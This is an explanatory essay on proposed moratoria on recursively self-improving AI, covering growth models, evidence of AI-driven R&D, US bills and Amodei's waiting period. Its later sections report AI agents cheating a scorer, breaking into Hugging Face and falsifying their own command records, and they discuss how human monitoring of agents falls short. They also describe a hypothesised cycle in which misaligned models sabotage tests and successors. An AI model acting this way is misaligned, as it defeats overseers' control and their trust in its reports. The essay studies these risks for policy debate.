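# Should self-improving AI be paused? The case for and against a moratorium, and the foresight needed to judge it

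## What is self-improving AI, and how far has it come?

Self-improving AI is artificial intelligence that helps make itself or its successors more capable. It might correct a single line of an engineer's code or, in principle, do the whole job. Recursive self-improvement (RSI) is a loop in which each generation of AI helps build the next, which is then better at building the one after. The idea is about sixty years old, and for most of that time philosophers and a few computer scientists debated it as a hypothetical. It became a practical matter in the mid-2020s, when the companies that build frontier models (the most capable AI models at a given time) began using those models for much of the coding and part of the research behind their successors. Some legislators, researchers and AI executives now want to slow, pause or ban that work.

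### Tools, researchers and full RSI

An AI tool speeds up a human researcher's work by drafting code, looking for bugs or summarising papers. The researcher still chooses what to test, runs the experiment and judges the result.

AI can also carry out the research while people direct it. A person sets the goal, and an AI agent (a model that takes a long series of actions on its own) forms a hypothesis, trains a small model to test it and evaluates the results. According to GoogleWatchBlog's *Gemini entwickelt sich jetzt selbst* (2026), Google's agents already do this in parts of the research behind Gemini, the company's main family of models, and control a portion of Gemini's computing power for this work.

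In full recursive self-improvement (RSI), a model builds its successor with no human involvement. Three leading developers, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, all say that people still direct the work.

The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* uses "RSI" only for the fully autonomous case, whereas the head of Google's AI laboratory, DeepMind, uses it for a loop that still involves people. A headline announcing RSI may therefore refer to either.

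### Good's argument

The British mathematician I. J. Good gave the case for runaway self-improvement its classic form in 1965:

1. Suppose that people build an "ultraintelligent machine", one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. The ultraintelligent machine can therefore design better machines than people can.
4. Those machines are better designers still, so they can design better ones again, and so on. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion" and thought it would leave human intelligence far behind.

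The third step follows from the first two, but the argument can fail at the fourth, because improvements can continue forever and still add up to little if each one is smaller or slower to arrive than the last. Good assumed without argument that this would not happen (he wrote "unquestionably"). In 2010 the philosopher David Chalmers tried to support this assumption with his proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. Whether anything like this thesis holds is largely a question about growth rates, which a little mathematics makes easier to discuss.

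### A simple growth model

Two forces pull against each other in any research programme. More effort buys faster progress, but the easy discoveries run out. A standard form of equation in the economics of innovation has room for both:

dA/dt = A^(1−b) × R^k

A is the capability of the best AI, dA/dt is how fast it grows, and R is research effort. The exponent k measures the returns to effort. With k = 1, doubling the effort doubles the speed; with k = 0.5, doubling the effort raises it by only about 41%. The exponent b measures how much harder ideas become to find as A rises. With b = 0, a constant research staff keeps capability growing at a constant percentage rate. With b = 1, the same staff adds the same amount of capability every year, so each doubling takes twice as long as the one before it.

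If AI does all the research, R rises in proportion to A. Substituting A for R gives dA/dt = A^(1−b+k), and dividing by A gives the percentage growth rate, A^(k−b). If k is greater than b, this rate rises as capability grows. If k is smaller than b, it falls, even though AI is doing all the research and getting better at it. Each doubling of capability takes 2^(b−k) times as long as the one before.

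Suppose that b = 1 and that the first doubling takes 12 months:

| Returns to effort | Second doubling | Tenth doubling | Time for all ten (about a thousandfold) |
|---|---|---|---|
| k = 1.2 | 10.4 months | 3.4 months | 5.8 years |
| k = 1.0 | 12 months | 12 months | 10 years |
| k = 0.8 | 13.8 months | 41.8 months | 20.2 years |

The difference is barely visible at the second doubling but enormous by the tenth. With k = 1.2, the doubling times shrink so quickly that the equation reaches infinity after about 93 months. Nothing physical can grow to infinity, so some limit outside the equation would have to end the growth, and the equation can't be used to predict where.

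The model depends on strong assumptions. The first is that AI does all the research. If people keep doing a tenth of the steps at their old speed, the whole process can go at most ten times faster, however good the AI becomes. The second is that an AI with twice the capability does twice the research, which depends on what "twice the capability" means. The third is that there is no shortage of computing power or experiments. A laboratory with ten times as many ideas gains much less than tenfold if its chips can test only as many as before. The model's two exponents also stay fixed, whereas real ones could change.

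The philosopher Nick Bostrom used a related equation in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, in which the speed of improvement equals "optimization power" (design effort, weighted by quality) divided by "recalcitrance" (the effort each further unit of improvement takes). He supposed that effort rises in step with the system's intelligence and that recalcitrance falls as intelligence rises or, in the terms used above, that k = 1 and b = 0. Under these assumptions, intelligence grows a thousandfold within 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months.

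### Thorstad's objections

Thorstad's *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2022) is the fullest philosophical attack on these growth assumptions. He grants, for the sake of argument, that machines may approach human intelligence, but denies that self-improvement would then drive a long period of accelerating growth, lasting until machines exceed people in intelligence by as much as people exceed mice. He argues that this claim needs a great deal of evidence, and that many growth curves that look explosive later flatten out. One of his examples is a 1960 model of world population, which fitted past data with the same kind of accelerating curve that Bostrom uses and predicted an infinite population on 13 November 2026.

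Much of Thorstad's case rests on falling research productivity. He compares research to fishing in a pond that is never restocked, where the easiest fish are caught first. A billion dollars of drug research (adjusted for inflation) yielded more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s and less than one in the 2000s. Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years, held from 1971 to 2014 only because the industry increased its research effort about eighteenfold. He adds that replacing human researchers with artificial ones would not help much, because the difficulty lies in the problems themselves.

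This is good evidence that b is greater than zero, and it counts heavily against Bostrom's version of the model, but it does not show that b is greater than k. Over those 43 years, the transistor count doubled about 21 times while research effort doubled about four times. For the equation to produce that history, k has to be roughly five times b. By this arithmetic, Thorstad's own leading example of exhausted ideas falls well within the explosive range. He does not consider this argument, and it should not be given too much weight, because a transistor count does not measure ability to do research.

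He also objects that exponential growth in computing power has tended to produce only linear gains in performance, citing a survey that found this pattern in chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and the modelling of oil reservoirs. Transistor counts rose about 33 million times between 1972 and 2022, and few people would call computers 33 million times more intelligent. If research ability grows that slowly with its inputs, then R is nowhere near proportional to A and the loop loses its force. A defender can answer that the pattern depends partly on the units used. Chess ratings, for example, are logarithmic. Every 400 points multiplies a player's odds against a fixed opponent by ten, so a linear gain in rating is an exponential gain in odds. The strength of the loop depends on how much research a better model gets done, which neither unit measures and nobody had measured when he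 wrote.

Thorstad also points to bottlenecks and physical limits. A single slow step can hold up the whole process, and chip factories, mines and power stations take time to build. Transistors were already only about ten times as wide as an atom. The reply is that such limits show that growth must stop somewhere, but not that it will stop soon. The Decoder reports that human code review has become the bottleneck at Anthropic, and Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* adds that the company's agents spend around 80% of their session time waiting for human input. This is the slowdown Thorstad predicts, but it lasts only as long as people stay in the loop, and full RSI means removing them. A shortage of chips or electricity would be harder to get around.

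Thorstad seems right that the positive arguments are thin. Chalmers supports the proportionality thesis with one comparison, between Alan Turing, who helped invent the computer, and an average person. Thorstad replies that this comparison covers only the very start of the field, when easy discoveries were plentiful. It also confuses intelligence with skill at design, since some of Turing's contemporaries may well have been cleverer than he was but designed no computers.

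Still, his argument is about growth by several orders of magnitude. He concedes that falling productivity may not severely threaten research that goes only "a hop, skip or a jump beyond current knowledge". Three or four quick doublings would not be an intelligence explosion in his sense, but they could matter a good deal to anyone who has to supervise the systems.

### How much of the research AI does now

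For a long time the available evidence came mostly from benchmarks, which are standard sets of test problems. CORE-Bench, for example, tests whether a model can reproduce a published paper's results using the paper's code and data. Success rates rose from roughly 20% in 2024 to the top of the scale fifteen months later, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. But Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) warn in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* that benchmarks may not reflect how far companies have automated their work. They propose tracking other measures, such as the share of research spending that goes to capital.

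Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published an index of this kind in September 2026. It uses a scale from the research group Epoch AI that runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (AI works with no human in the loop). At AL4 the AI "leads", meaning it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work had reached at least AL3, where AI does large portions of a task under close direction, but no area had reached AL5. The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* gives the starting point as 1% in March.

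Anthropic compiled these figures itself from Slack messages and other internal records. They also measure the amount of work done rather than its results, so the 26% could be mostly routine tasks that contribute little to the next model.

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, made a comparable claim the same month. In a post titled *Research acceleration*, it said that, by its own measurements, it had built an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities, so the system counts as AI that does research under direction, which is some distance from full RSI.

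### Whether progress has sped up

AI doing more of the work does not guarantee faster progress. By mid-2026 Claude was writing most of Anthropic's code, about 80% according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, and contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Coding is only part of a researcher's job, so this does not mean they did eight times as much research. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, applied several standard economic models to the eightfold figure. All of them implied that coding agents alone had more than doubled a researcher's effective output, if the new code was as good and as concise as the old. Others at METR disagree with him.

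Staff surveys give larger estimates, but they are weaker evidence. In informal polls in the autumn, Anthropic employees who used its most capable internal model put their productivity at around 12 times what it would have been without AI, The Indian Express reports. METR gave those answers little weight because respondents had put little effort into them and because one person's productivity gain is not the same as the company's. In a May review of an earlier Anthropic staff survey, METR (2026) had already criticised the sample size and the framing of the questions, among other things, and cited its own research showing that such answers tend to be badly calibrated.

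The best evidence so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Over 11 weeks, a small team interviewed about 15 employees and examined data on released and unreleased models, staffing and training compute (the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model). The team concluded that Anthropic now improves its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives METR's range as 1.3 to 3 times. On Anthropic's own composite of benchmark scores, the pace since October 2025 was 1.9 times the earlier pace (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

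METR tentatively estimates that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, mostly by assisting researchers rather than replacing them. It is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

The doubling is uncertain. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. The index covers tasks whose answers are easy to check, and progress in earlier years may have been unusually slow, which would exaggerate the increase. Outsiders cannot check the reasoning because Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster.

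Even so, the estimates have been rising. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the technical report for Claude Opus 5.5, six weeks earlier, had given a speedup of at least 1.5 times, and the one for Haiku 5.5 gave about 1.7. METR's figure was higher because it included models that Anthropic had not released. As thezvi concedes, one could still read the record of public models alone as a single jump, with no change of pace before or after it.

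Even if the doubling is real, it doesn't show whether growth will feed on itself. In the growth equation, handing research to AI raises R, which speeds up progress whether k is larger or smaller than b. Both cases therefore predict a burst of speed now and differ only later, once AI does nearly all the research and the one-off gain from automating it has ended. METR saw no significant bottleneck that would stop progress over the next 12 months, but Infobae reports that METR changed its view of the possible obstacles several times during the work and has little confidence in the conclusion. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, similarly cautions in *When AI Builds AI* that an extreme intelligence explosion may be difficult either to detect or to rule out in advance.

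Google has since joined the companies that report an effect. Koray Kavukcuoglu, who runs Google DeepMind, told the *Financial Times* at the end of November that self-improvement was driving the recent leap in Gemini's capabilities, according to *Google DeepMind chief says AI models are now helping build better AI* (Mathur, 2026). *AI 自我改進帶動 Gemini 能力躍升 Google DeepMind 主管稱仍須保留人類監督* (2026), from the Hong Kong technology site unwire.hk, points out that he did not say how large the effect was. Without a figure, the statement adds little to the evidence on speed. Google plans to give its agents a growing share of Gemini's computing power, though Kavukcuoglu said that people would keep overseeing the process because of the risk of losing control of more capable systems.

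## What would a moratorium forbid, and who wants one?

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that works on risks from powerful technologies, published the best-known call for a pause. Its open letter asked AI laboratories to stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. In October 2025 FLI published a shorter statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses people at nearly every mental task. The prohibition would last until scientists broadly agreed that developers could build superintelligence safely and the public strongly supported building it.

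Both texts set the limit by how capable a model is. The 2026 proposals are more detailed, and some target self-improvement directly. Their main sponsors are Senator Bernie Sanders, Representatives Greg Casar and Ro Khanna, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, whose proposal is much milder.

| Proposal | What it would stop | What ends it | Status, early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (Sanders and Casar): pause | Training or modifying models above 10^25 operations; deploying unreleased ones | A new federal department is staffed and has set safety rules | In committee in both chambers |
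| The same act: ban | Developing or deploying superintelligence | Nothing; it is permanent | In committee in both chambers |
| Human Control Over AI Act (Khanna) | Models that recursively self-improve or alter their own controls | Federal safeguards exist and an agency approves | Announced in September |
| Waiting period (Amodei) | Using a much more capable new model to improve later ones | 60 to 90 days pass | No bill yet |
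| Anthropic's own rule | The same, except for safety and security work | 14 days pass | Voluntary |
| FLI statement, September 2026 | Use of RSI beyond some limit | Research has made RSI safe | Appeal to governments |
| Coordinated pausing (2023) | Work on models similar to one that failed a danger test | Developers reach safety thresholds | Academic proposal |

### The Sanders and Casar bills

Sanders, an independent from Vermont, announced the act on 3 September 2026. According to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026), he was the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban on superintelligence. He introduced the Senate bill, S. 5493, on 23 September, and Casar, a Texas Democrat, introduced the House bill, H.R. 10538, the next day.

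The pause applies to "advanced" AI. The Hong Kong newspaper The Standard reports that the House bill generally defines this as a system trained with at least 10^25 operations, a threshold that the head of a new Department of Artificial Intelligence would adjust each year. Outside researchers estimate that training GPT-4 took roughly twice that many, so the pause would cover today's frontier models and many older ones. Companies could not train, modify or fine-tune (further train) a covered model, or deploy one that was still unreleased. Read literally, the bill would also stop a company from retraining a released model to fix a safety flaw.

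The pause would end once the new department was fully staffed and had issued the required safety rules. Its length would therefore depend very little on whether anyone had learned to control self-improving AI. A president could shorten the pause by filling the posts quickly and approving weak rules, or prolong it by leaving some posts empty.

The scope of the permanent ban depends heavily on its definition of superintelligence. According to The Standard, the House bill covers AI that surpasses human cognitive abilities across most fields, or that can take actions capable of destroying or disempowering humanity. Sanders and Casar's own summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, sets a lower bar, under which a system qualifies if it matches people across "a broad range of domains or tasks", or if someone could easily modify it to do so. A court could plausibly find that some models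 already on sale meet that test.

The House bill would also restrict systems that could help create superintelligence, and this provision comes closest to addressing self-improvement. Individuals who recklessly breached certain provisions could face fines and up to 20 years in prison. The act would also direct the United States to seek international agreements against superintelligence, according to *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence and Temporarily Pause*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders.

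### Limits on self-improvement itself

On 12 September, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) called for slower progress in AI. Khanna, a California Democrat, replied the same day that "we need to stop, ban self-improving AI" (The Tribune, *It doesn't go nearly far enough*, 2026).

By the end of the month, Khanna had given CNBC a summary of a bill. *Ro Khanna plans a bill to ban self-improving AI, CNBC reports* (Stan, 2026) lists its main terms. The bill would ban recursively self-improving models, as well as models that alter, without human direction, their basic goals or the controls used to contain them and shut them down. Both bans would hold until federal safeguards were in place and a new agency had approved the activity. Because the agency could approve it, the bill is a moratorium rather than a permanent ban, and in practice it might work like a licensing system that prohibits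 the activity by default.

The same agency would license the training and deployment of models, audit frontier developers and regulate the advanced chips they use. Employees who disabled a kill switch or knowingly deployed an unauthorised system would face criminal penalties. Khanna says he based the bill on talks with AI safety nonprofits, including METR, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and Palisade Research, rather than on requests from AI executives. Stan does not report a definition of recursive self-improvement, though what the ban covers depends on one.

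FLI's latest demand is looser. On 28 September, in *We must pressure AI companies to immediately limit the use of recursive self-improvement*, its policy director Brakel (2026) urged countries to press companies to limit RSI at once, "until the research to make it safe has been done". He credits the idea to the UN human rights chief, Volker Türk. A limit could be anything from a modest cap to a complete stop. This proposal ties the end of the limit to scientific progress more closely than the other 2026 proposals do, but Brakel does not suggest who would judge that the research was complete.

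He was responding to a milder appeal that the leaders of Finland and Norway had launched a week earlier. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) has 22 signatures, from the leaders and ministers of 20 countries and the president of the European Commission. No American or Chinese leader signed it. The signatories want mandatory testing before deployment, independent evaluation, shared reporting of serious incidents and, possibly, an international institution that could convene states when AI crosses capability thresholds. They do not ask for a pause or mention self-improvement.

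### Amodei's waiting period

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) called for an option to pause. The company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, does not want to use that option now. His *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 30 November 2026) proposed five principles for a law on frontier AI: risk assessments, testing and auditing, independent evaluators embedded in the companies, a speed limit to prevent full RSI, and limits on the pace of the frontier as a whole.

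Under the speed limit, a company that had trained a significantly more capable model would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to improve the next one. A qualified agency could extend the wait, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a partisan source. Amodei compares the measure to a control rod in a nuclear reactor, saying it would keep the loop from accelerating out of control and give people time to study a new model before it helps build its successor.

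Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version for itself, which Amodei calls an experiment. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, notes that safety and security work is exempt. Anthropic may lengthen the period over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving itself*.

In the growth equation from the previous section, capability can reach infinity only because research effort rises with it from moment to moment. With a waiting period, today's research effort depends on the best model of 60 or 90 days ago. Models that existed at the start of a wait do all the research during it, so capability can rise only by a finite amount before the wait ends. Any wait, however short, therefore prevents capability from reaching infinity. But growth can still speed up from one wait to the next, and nothing limits how much better each new model is than the last.

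The length of the wait still matters in practice. Ignoring development time, a 90-day wait allows at most four generations a year, a 60-day wait six, and a 14-day wait 26. *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)*, published in the policy newsletter Hyperdimensional in early 2026, put the interval between new models at three to four months and suggested that automated research might cut it to one or two. If new models arrive every three to four months, a 90-day wait would leave each model little time to work on its successor, while a 14-day wait would make little difference.

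Most critics of the proposal think it is too weak. Andrew Yoon of the AI safety nonprofit CivAI said that nothing in it would stop progress from "dramatically accelerating", according to Common Dreams (2026). By the equation above, he is right about the waiting period, though Amodei's other principles include powers to block training. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, is scathing about the 14 days. He assumes, optimistically in his view, that a loop that had taken off would still need six more generations of Claude to reach the level that worries him. Six waits of 14 days would total 84 days, while six waits of the length Amodei wants in law would total 12 to 18 months.

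Other proposals would require companies to deploy a model publicly for three to nine months before using it in their own research. Lorica (2026), in *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, doubts that this would help much, because public use may not reveal the risks of giving a model access to a laboratory's research tools and training systems.

Other critics think Amodei goes too far. According to Freedom Bunker, Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, complains that Amodei has no plan for keeping regulators in line, and that large companies would end up writing rules that shut out smaller rivals. Amodei's rules would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, which weakens the second complaint but does not address the first.

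Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He argues that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that AI has great benefits and that AI can be built safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

The worry about authoritarian states counts only against a pause that some countries don't observe. TheZvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, asks Amodei to say whether he would support an indefinite pause that binds every country, and presumes that he would not. If he would not, his case against it has to rest on the benefits of AI and on his confidence that developers can build it safely. The benefits count more heavily against a long pause than a short one.

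The remaining point, confidence about safety, is thinly supported. TheZvi finds no explanation of why Amodei holds this belief or how Anthropic would discover that it was wrong. The promise to stop also leaves the decision to Anthropic, though Amodei himself writes that no one should trust self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution.

### Pauses triggered by a test

A pause could instead begin only when a model turns out to be dangerous. Alaga and Schuett, in *Coordinated pausing*, set out such a scheme in 2023 at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute. It has five steps:

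1. Developers or outside testers check frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
2. If a model fails, its developer stops training it and stops developing and deploying similar models.
3. Other developers receive notice and pause work on similar models too.
4. The developer contains the model, investigates why it failed and tries to make it safer.
5. Work resumes once the developers have reached certain safety thresholds.

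During the pause, developers would also restrict access to similar models already in use and hold back related research. The scheme could rely on public pressure alone, an agreement among developers, a single auditor who tests everyone's models, or a legal duty. Alaga and Schuett consider antitrust law one of the main obstacles, because an agreement among competitors to stop work could breach it. They suggest that passing notices through a third party might ease the problem.

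Alaga and Schuett cite a survey of 51 experts in which 93% agreed that laboratories should pause if they detect "sufficiently dangerous capabilities". People who agree with this may still disagree about what "sufficiently" means. Alaga and Schuett don't specify the danger threshold or how alike two models must be to count as similar. The scheme would restrain self-improving AI only if the tests covered the ability to do AI research and somebody decided how much of that ability was too much.

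Amodei's fifth principle is close to this. It would bar developers from training or deploying models beyond set capability thresholds without matching gains in safety and security. NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI* calls the idea "checkpoints", as opposed to an open-ended pause. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield, researchers at the AI Futures Project, think case-by-case regulation of this kind must fail because nobody knows how to reliably predict a model's dangers. In their view, companies would continue to act dangerously but with official approval, Common Dreams reports.

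If they are right, the objection also applies to coordinated pausing. A general moratorium avoids it only at the start, because people can stop all frontier training without testing anything. Someone would still need much the same tests to judge when it is safe to resume.

### Legal status after the November elections

None of these measures is law. S. 5493 is before the Senate Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation, and H.R. 10538 is before the House Committee on Oversight and Government Reform. Both bills will lapse if they have not passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and Sanders and Casar would then have to reintroduce them. In Britain, the MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill in September that would prohibit the development of superintelligence, but it is a private member's bill, and few of those pass without government support.

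The November elections improved the American bills' chances of a hearing. Democrats take control of Congress in January, according to *Страх от загуба на контрол*, a report on the Bulgarian news site Actualno. Representative Yassamin Ansari, an original sponsor of the House bill, wants her party to put the pause and the ban at the top of its agenda from the first day, The Standard reports. It is unclear whether most Democrats agree with her.

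Trump remained president after the elections, and his administration's Executive Order 14409 rejects what it calls overly burdensome regulation and rules out mandatory licensing before companies release new models. Congress can override a veto only with a two-thirds vote in both chambers, so a pause is unlikely to become law before 2029 unless the administration changes its position. The day before the elections, Lorica expected the more ambitious ideas to struggle in Congress but thought some might become loyalty tests in the 2028 Democratic presidential primary.

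No bill would enact Amodei's waiting period, although he says he will make advocating for his principles one of his top priorities. He wants any federal law to set a minimum that states could exceed. Charlie Bullock, a policy director at the think tank LawAI, doubts that Anthropic will follow through. He points out that the only federal bill the company has supported, an industry draft from October, would have overridden some state laws and restricted the government's power to block dangerous models. As a test, Bullock suggests that someone write the strong bill Amodei describes and that Anthropic then say publicly whether it supports it.

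### Where the line would fall

Lorica asks whether a ban on RSI would prohibit a company from using a coding agent to improve a training pipeline (the software that trains a model), or from using an agent to run experiments and select the best results. Without a clear definition, he is not sure what a ban would prohibit. A model that designs its own successor is a much clearer case of RSI, but the proposals differ even on that.

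The Sanders and Casar pause would not directly forbid any of this work. A coding agent already on the market could keep improving training software, another agent could run experiments on models trained with fewer than 10^25 operations, and a model could draw up a complete design for its successor. The developer would break the law only by training a model above the threshold. However, the restriction on systems that could help create superintelligence, if read broadly, could cover all three activities, including even ordinary use of today's coding agents.

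Khanna's ban would clearly cover a model that designs and builds its successor. It may or may not cover the other two agents. An agent that improves a pipeline is not changing itself, and a person still decides whether to train a new model with the result. But if that new model improves the pipeline used to train the one after it, the whole process is recursive even though no single step appears to be.

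Amodei's waiting period would cover all three activities, but only until a new frontier model's wait ended. During those weeks, engineers could not use the model even for minor improvements to the training software of a more capable successor, though they could use an older model for the same job. After the wait, the rule would no longer prevent full RSI, so preventing it would depend on other parts of the law, such as the power to block internal training. Coordinated pausing would cover none of the three unless a model had failed a test.

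These differences come from what each proposal measures. Training compute is the easiest to check, since an inspector can estimate it from the number of chips and the length of the training run. But it measures a model's size and is a poor guide to whether humans or AI did the research. Self-improvement also weakens any fixed compute limit, because better algorithms achieve the same result with fewer operations. If the compute needed for a given capability halves every year, a model that takes 8 × 10^25 operations today will take 10^25 in three years. The new department could lower the limit each year, but it would have to keep pace with the self-improvement it was trying to control. A compute limit could also miss faster progress, since METR's assessment of Anthropic found that the company's progress had sped up for reasons other than faster growth in compute.

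Capability is closer to what people fear. In the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, "pacing" means controlling when developers build AIs above a specified level of capability. This requires a way to measure capability. As of June 2026, metrics for RSI and loss of control did not exist, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). Testers can measure a model's abilities only after some training, so a ban on developing superintelligence also has to rely partly on prediction.

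A relative threshold such as "significantly more capable" does not require a definition of superintelligence, but companies could get around it by improving their models in small steps. Freedom Bunker reports that Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. Under Amodei's rule, someone would have to decide which of them, if any, started a new waiting period.

The third option is to regulate who does the work. The AL0 to AL5 scale that Anthropic uses for its index could be a starting point. A ban on AL5, where no person is involved, would forbid nothing that Anthropic says it does today, and a company could comply by paying someone to approve the AI's decisions without reading them. A ban starting at AL4 would affect about a quarter of Anthropic's AI research and development, by its own count. One starting at AL3 would affect more than 90%, including much work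 that people still direct closely.

Inspectors would also need to see internal messages, code and experiment records to tell these levels apart, so such a law would depend on the embedded evaluators that Amodei and Khanna both propose. Even with full access, inspectors would find some cases hard to judge, such as software that makes training cheaper, which can serve safety research and the next frontier model equally well.

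## Would a pause make the eventual outcome safer?

The main argument for a pause is that it would give people time to make self-improving AI safe. Suppose, for now, that every company and country complies. The argument then has four premises:

1. RSI may move faster than people can understand and check it.
2. People who lose control of a powerful AI system may never regain it.
3. Safety work takes calendar time, because researchers have to run experiments, find out what went wrong and try again.
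4. During a pause, safety work would continue while capabilities stood still.

A pause would gain nothing if it delayed safety work as much as everything else, and most objections are based on this worry. It is easier to show why people might want more time.

### How people could lose control

People already check very little of what AI agents do inside the leading companies. In *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) used Anthropic's own reports to estimate that people there read about 50 of the roughly 100,000 transcripts that automated monitors flag as possibly harmful each week. Those 50 make up about 0.0001% of all agent activity, or less.

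Such a small sample could be enough if the monitors and tests picked out the right cases. But standard tests recently failed to distinguish models in normal use from models that researchers had trained to be misaligned, meaning they pursue goals their developers did not intend. According to Pistillo and colleagues, models are also getting better at recognising when they are being tested and behaving differently.

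Faster progress would leave less time for checking. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 for the ratio k/b in the growth equation. On these estimates, if AI did all the research and nothing else held it up, progress would become ten times faster within about 18 months, and a year's worth of today's progress would take about five weeks. The estimates rest on limited historical data from three subfields of AI research, so they are evidence that this could happen, but not that it is likely.

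Loss of control could become permanent if a misaligned agent worked on its own successor. The agent might corrupt the training data so that the successor shared its goals, or sabotage the tests that would have revealed the problem. The company would then hand more of its research to a more capable system with the same flaw. Pistillo and colleagues call this a "misalignment cycle". The cycle is a hypothesis, but it doesn't require an intelligence explosion or even full RSI, so a moratorium that covered only full RSI would leave part of the danger in place.

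### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, spent six days at OpenAI investigating. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (METR, 2026), is the fullest independent account of what the agents did.

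On 8 July, OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a cybersecurity test. Each agent had to use a particular flaw in a piece of software to retrieve a hidden string. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but they all installed software from the same internal server. Mistakes in the test made some agents' tasks impossible, and those agents began looking for ways to cheat. One of them set up a message board by creating folders in the server's cache.

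About 1,200 agents used the board, posting more than 70,000 messages and files by 13 July. Within hours they had found a way to generate the flag for any task. They wrongly expected an automated scorer to check how they got it, so hundreds worked on ways to deceive the scorer or tamper with it.

On 10 July, an agent found working Hugging Face credentials on the open internet. The next day, agents began running their own code on the company's servers. About 700 took part, mainly to learn how the scorer worked. Their written reasoning shows they recognised that the attack was outside their task. In about 7% of the transcripts METR examined, agents also falsified parts of the record of their own commands, though only in small tests.

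This is strong evidence that OpenAI could not reliably contain its agents. The falsified records are particularly worrying because people depend on such records to find out what went wrong. The incident also illustrates why investigators need calendar time. The events they studied took less than a week, but their report appeared more than six weeks after the attack, and they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable.

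However, the agents were trying to pass a test, not build a successor. The incident therefore doesn't show how fast RSI would go, or whether misalignment would pass from one generation to the next. The investigators did not examine how the behaviour arose in training or how good OpenAI's safeguards were.

The incident may have happened simply because OpenAI's safeguards were poor, which the company could fix without a pause. Several readers of *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, an essay by the METR investigator Ajeya Cotra, asked why OpenAI had not run the test on machines with no outside connection. Researchers quoted in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) doubt that better security alone would prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. Agents that do AI research would also be harder to isolate, since they need shared code, data and computing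 power.

Cotra considers the incident more than halfway from the cheating that was publicly known six months earlier to a full AI takeover. This is a personal judgement, and it is hard to know what "halfway" would mean. Her more specific worry is that these agents were trying to fool a scorer and made little effort to hide from people. Agents that did try to hide might not leave such a clear warning.

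### Access to more capable models

Some problems appear only in more capable models, so researchers can't study them in weaker ones. The coordinated cheating of July 2026 is an example. Six months earlier, the typical known case was a single agent that edited a test or opened an answer file. If a pause had begun then, researchers would have had little reason to study how a thousand agents might cheat together.

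This objection was central to a 2023 debate that the blogger Scott Alexander summarised in *Pause For Thought*. Nora Belrose, an AI researcher who opposed a pause, argued that safety research done before capable models existed had led the field into dead ends, and gave Bostrom's *Superintelligence* as an example. Daniel Filan replied that Bostrom had got some things right and had anticipated part of the direction of later research. Alexander concluded that some of Bostrom's theory had been useful but most of his practical speculation looked outdated.

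Belrose makes a good case against research without capable models, but during a pause in 2026 researchers would still have today's models, which have plenty of known faults that nobody has fixed. The objection does imply that a pause becomes less useful the longer it lasts, because researchers will gradually learn most of what they can from the existing models.

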